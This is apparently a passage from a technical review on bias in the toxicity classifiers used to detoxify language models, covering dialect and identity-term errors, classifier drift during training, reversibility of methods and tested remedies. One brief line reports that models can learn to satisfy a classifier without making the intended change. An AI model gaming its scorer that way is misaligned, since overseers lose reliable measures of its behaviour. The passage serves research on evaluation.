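Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find these errors in the scorers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on paired texts in African American English and mainstream English. The models' agreement with human preferences was 4% lower on average for African American English. They often scored the mainstream version of a text higher, and they steered conversations toward mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American English.

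Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that reward models scoring single tokens out of context gave higher values to tokens found only in African American English than to those found only in Standard American English. But in full reasoning problems, text in the dialect often scored lower, though the size and direction of the difference depended on the task and the model. A developer therefore can't detect this bias by scoring a list of dialect words or correct it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. This matters particularly for prefix classifiers, because they score the same word after many different prefixes.

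Yang also shows that the scorer isn't the only cause. Several recent language models still reason less accurately about questions in African American English, and the base models already learn differently from the two dialects during pretraining. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that open pretraining collections often underrepresent and misrepresent African American English. A gap in the trained generator may therefore have existed before the classifier was used, so comparing the generator with the untreated model is important.

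The strongest new evidence on identity terms comes from *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), which audited four training-data filters and three safety classifiers on web sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Llama-Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively. Two other systems showed similar gaps, but a list of slurs showed the reverse, at 3.5% and 5.7%, because it contains no trans-related vocabulary.

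Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the safety classifiers flagged. This seems to match the rarity calculation, but the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the share of false alarms in ordinary text could be lower. The students also agreed only moderately with each other.

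Misses can also be systematic. *Not Safe for All* (2026) finds that the text filters in image generators' safety systems miss toxic prompts more often when they are in a nonstandard dialect. The image generator behaved almost the same for all dialects, so the fault lay mainly in the text processing. If prefix classifiers share this weakness, training would discourage harmless dialect text while leaving some toxic dialect text among the examples the model learns to imitate.

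In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and tested the filters those reports describe. The filters reduced harmful text but left vulnerable groups even less represented in the training data. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still lists misreading dialect and suppressing legitimate speech about identity among the risks of detoxification.

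The newer studies confirm the first half of the 2021 finding, that scorers misjudge text by and about minority groups, though scorers differ in how they misjudge it. None of these studies trains a generator with a prefix classifier and measures the effect on such text. The evidence for the second half, that the errors pass into the trained model, still comes mainly from the older experiments, which used smaller models and cruder methods.

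### The classifier gets worse as the generator improves

A classifier's error rates describe its performance on the text used to measure them. Training makes the generator's output less like that text, so the classifier can become less useful even if it stays the same.

As training makes unwanted tokens rarer, a larger share of the classifier's flags are wrong. Suppose unwanted tokens fall from one in 100 to one in 1,000. In 10,000 tokens, the medium classifier then catches nine of the ten unwanted ones but still flags about 500 harmless ones, so the share of correct flags falls from 15% to under 2%. Further training with those flags would mostly suppress harmless tokens.

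Welbl and colleagues observed this effect when they asked people to rate continuations that Perspective API had scored above 0.75. People agreed with the high scores less as detoxification became stronger, until most of the texts were false positives. Many of these texts mentioned social groups. Among the most strongly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

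Training removes the faults that the classifier recognizes and leaves the ones it misses. Suppose a generator writes 100 bad replies, 90 with obvious insults that the classifier catches and 10 with veiled insults that it misses. If training eliminates 95% of the obvious insults and none of the veiled ones, 14.5 bad replies remain. The classifier catches 4.5 of these, so its detection rate has fallen from 90% to 31%. The number of bad replies it detects has fallen by 95%, but the actual number has fallen by about 86%.

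The generator may also start writing new kinds of bad replies. Researchers have found that models can learn to satisfy a classifier without making the change it was supposed to measure.

Checking whether the classifier's average score stays the same from token to token across fresh samples can reveal some of this drift without new labels. The check would still miss an insult that the classifier scores as harmless from beginning to end.

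### How much of the damage can a developer undo?

Developers often discover a classifier's mistakes only after training. How easily they can then repair the generator depends on where the method stored what it learned.

| Method | Quickest way to undo its effect | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|
| Guided decoding | Remove the classifier | Nothing |
| Director | Set γ to zero | The layers that both heads share |
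| DisCup | Remove the control prompt | Nothing |
| CRINGE | Go back to an earlier copy of the generator | Nothing, but all later training is lost |

Director is the only one of the three training methods with a built-in setting, γ, for how strongly the classifier's scores affect word probabilities. If its classifier head wrongly gives a harmless word a score of 0.5 when similar words get 0.9, the word keeps only 5% of its probability relative to the others with γ at 5, the setting that Arora and colleagues used for toxicity. Lowering γ to 2 raises this to 31%, while an insult with a score of 0.1 would still keep only about 1%. A lower γ can therefore undo much of the effect of mild errors while keeping most of the protection. Lowering γ doesn't help when the classifier gives a harmless word a score as low as an insult's.

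Even with γ at zero, the shared layers stay changed, unless the developer used the less safe version with a frozen language model.

A developer can remove DisCup's whole control prompt but can't weaken one learned preference within it, so correcting a mistake means training a new prompt. This takes fairly little compute because the prompt is short.

CRINGE's effects are spread through the generator's weights, so there is no separate part to remove. A developer who has kept an earlier copy of the model can correct the labels and train it again. Otherwise, further ordinary training on text that contains the suppressed words should bring them back. The imitation loss pushes hardest on improbable tokens, so recovery could be quick where such text exists. But the developer has to know which words and contexts to repair, and systematic errors are often hard to notice.

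### Remedies, and which of them have been tested

The earliest point to intervene is when annotators label the data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that annotators labelled less text as offensive when given information about dialect, but this result does not cover a generator trained on their labels. Xu and colleagues warn that better annotation can cost more, and that methods for training fair classifiers on biased data were still far from perfect in 2021.

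Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alarms. Welbl and colleagues tested three thresholds, and the mildest filter gave a large part of the benefit with the smallest drawbacks. They used Perspective API both to select the documents to remove and to score toxicity afterward, but human ratings confirmed that toxicity fell. A higher threshold also causes more misses, which matter most in methods that train the model to imitate every unflagged token instead of masking the doubtful ones.

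Soft weights make uncertain flags count for less. Suppose the 90 correct flags from the medium classifier have an average score of 0.95 and the 495 false alarms have an average score of 0.60. If each flag's weight is twice the amount by which its score exceeds 0.5, the correct flags have a total weight of 81 and the false alarms 99. The correct flags supply 45% of the weight, instead of the 15% they would supply if all flags counted equally. This works well if the classifier is less sure when it is wrong, but it won't protect a word like "Muslim" if the classifier confidently treats it as abuse.

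Zhang and Song chose the temperature for DisCup's weights based on the trained generator's overall performance, and didn't measure what happened to words the classifier wrongly flagged. At the low temperatures they chose, the weights are nearly all-or-nothing.

Relabeling the generator's new outputs addresses drift. Adolphs and colleagues did this in CRINGE's second round, and safety scores rose. However, an unchanged classifier repeats its old mistakes when it labels the new outputs. Retraining the classifier on people's judgments of those outputs would address both problems but cost more.

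Evaluating with a separate classifier can expose errors that the training classifier can't. For this reason, Welbl and colleagues filtered finished texts with their own classifier and graded them with Perspective API. The two classifiers may still share some biases, as in the similar check on CRINGE. If both wrongly score a dialect as toxic, the evaluation will miss the error.

In one case, human ratings contradicted the automatic grader. With the most heavily filtered model, Perspective API flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of mainstream prompts. People who read 100 continuations for each dialect gave average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference within the margin of error. Without this check, the researchers might have concluded that the model needed more filtering for one dialect. However, the raters weren't told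 the dialect, so their own ratings may have been biased.

False alarms take much less work to check than misses. If 15% of flags are correct, reviewing 200 random flags estimates that share with a standard error of about 2.5 points. But the medium classifier misses only ten unwanted tokens among the 9,415 it leaves unflagged, so a reviewer would have to read more than 900 tokens for each miss found. Welbl and colleagues had raters read extra texts with high scores, which is a good way to find false alarms but not misses. To find misses, a developer could focus on texts that a different classifier flags or that users complain about.

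The usual check on perplexity is also weaker than it looks. Welbl and colleagues prove that filtering finished texts can't raise the loss per token by more than

-(1/n) log ε

where n is the length of the text and ε is the lowest share of any kind of text that the filter lets through. If a filter rejects 99% of texts about actresses, ε is 0.01, and for texts of 100 tokens the loss rises by at most 0.046. The system would almost never write about actresses, yet its loss would hardly change. The proof covers only filters on finished text, but the researchers warn that trained models raise similar concerns. A large gap in loss between groups is good evidence of bias, while a small gap doesn't rule it out. Generating text about each group and reading it is a more direct test.

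Researchers have therefore tried higher thresholds, relabeling, separate graders and human ratings, mostly to see whether toxicity fell. No experiment with DisCup or CRINGE compares text by and about minority groups before and after training, so it is unknown whether any of these remedies would protect such text when either method is used.
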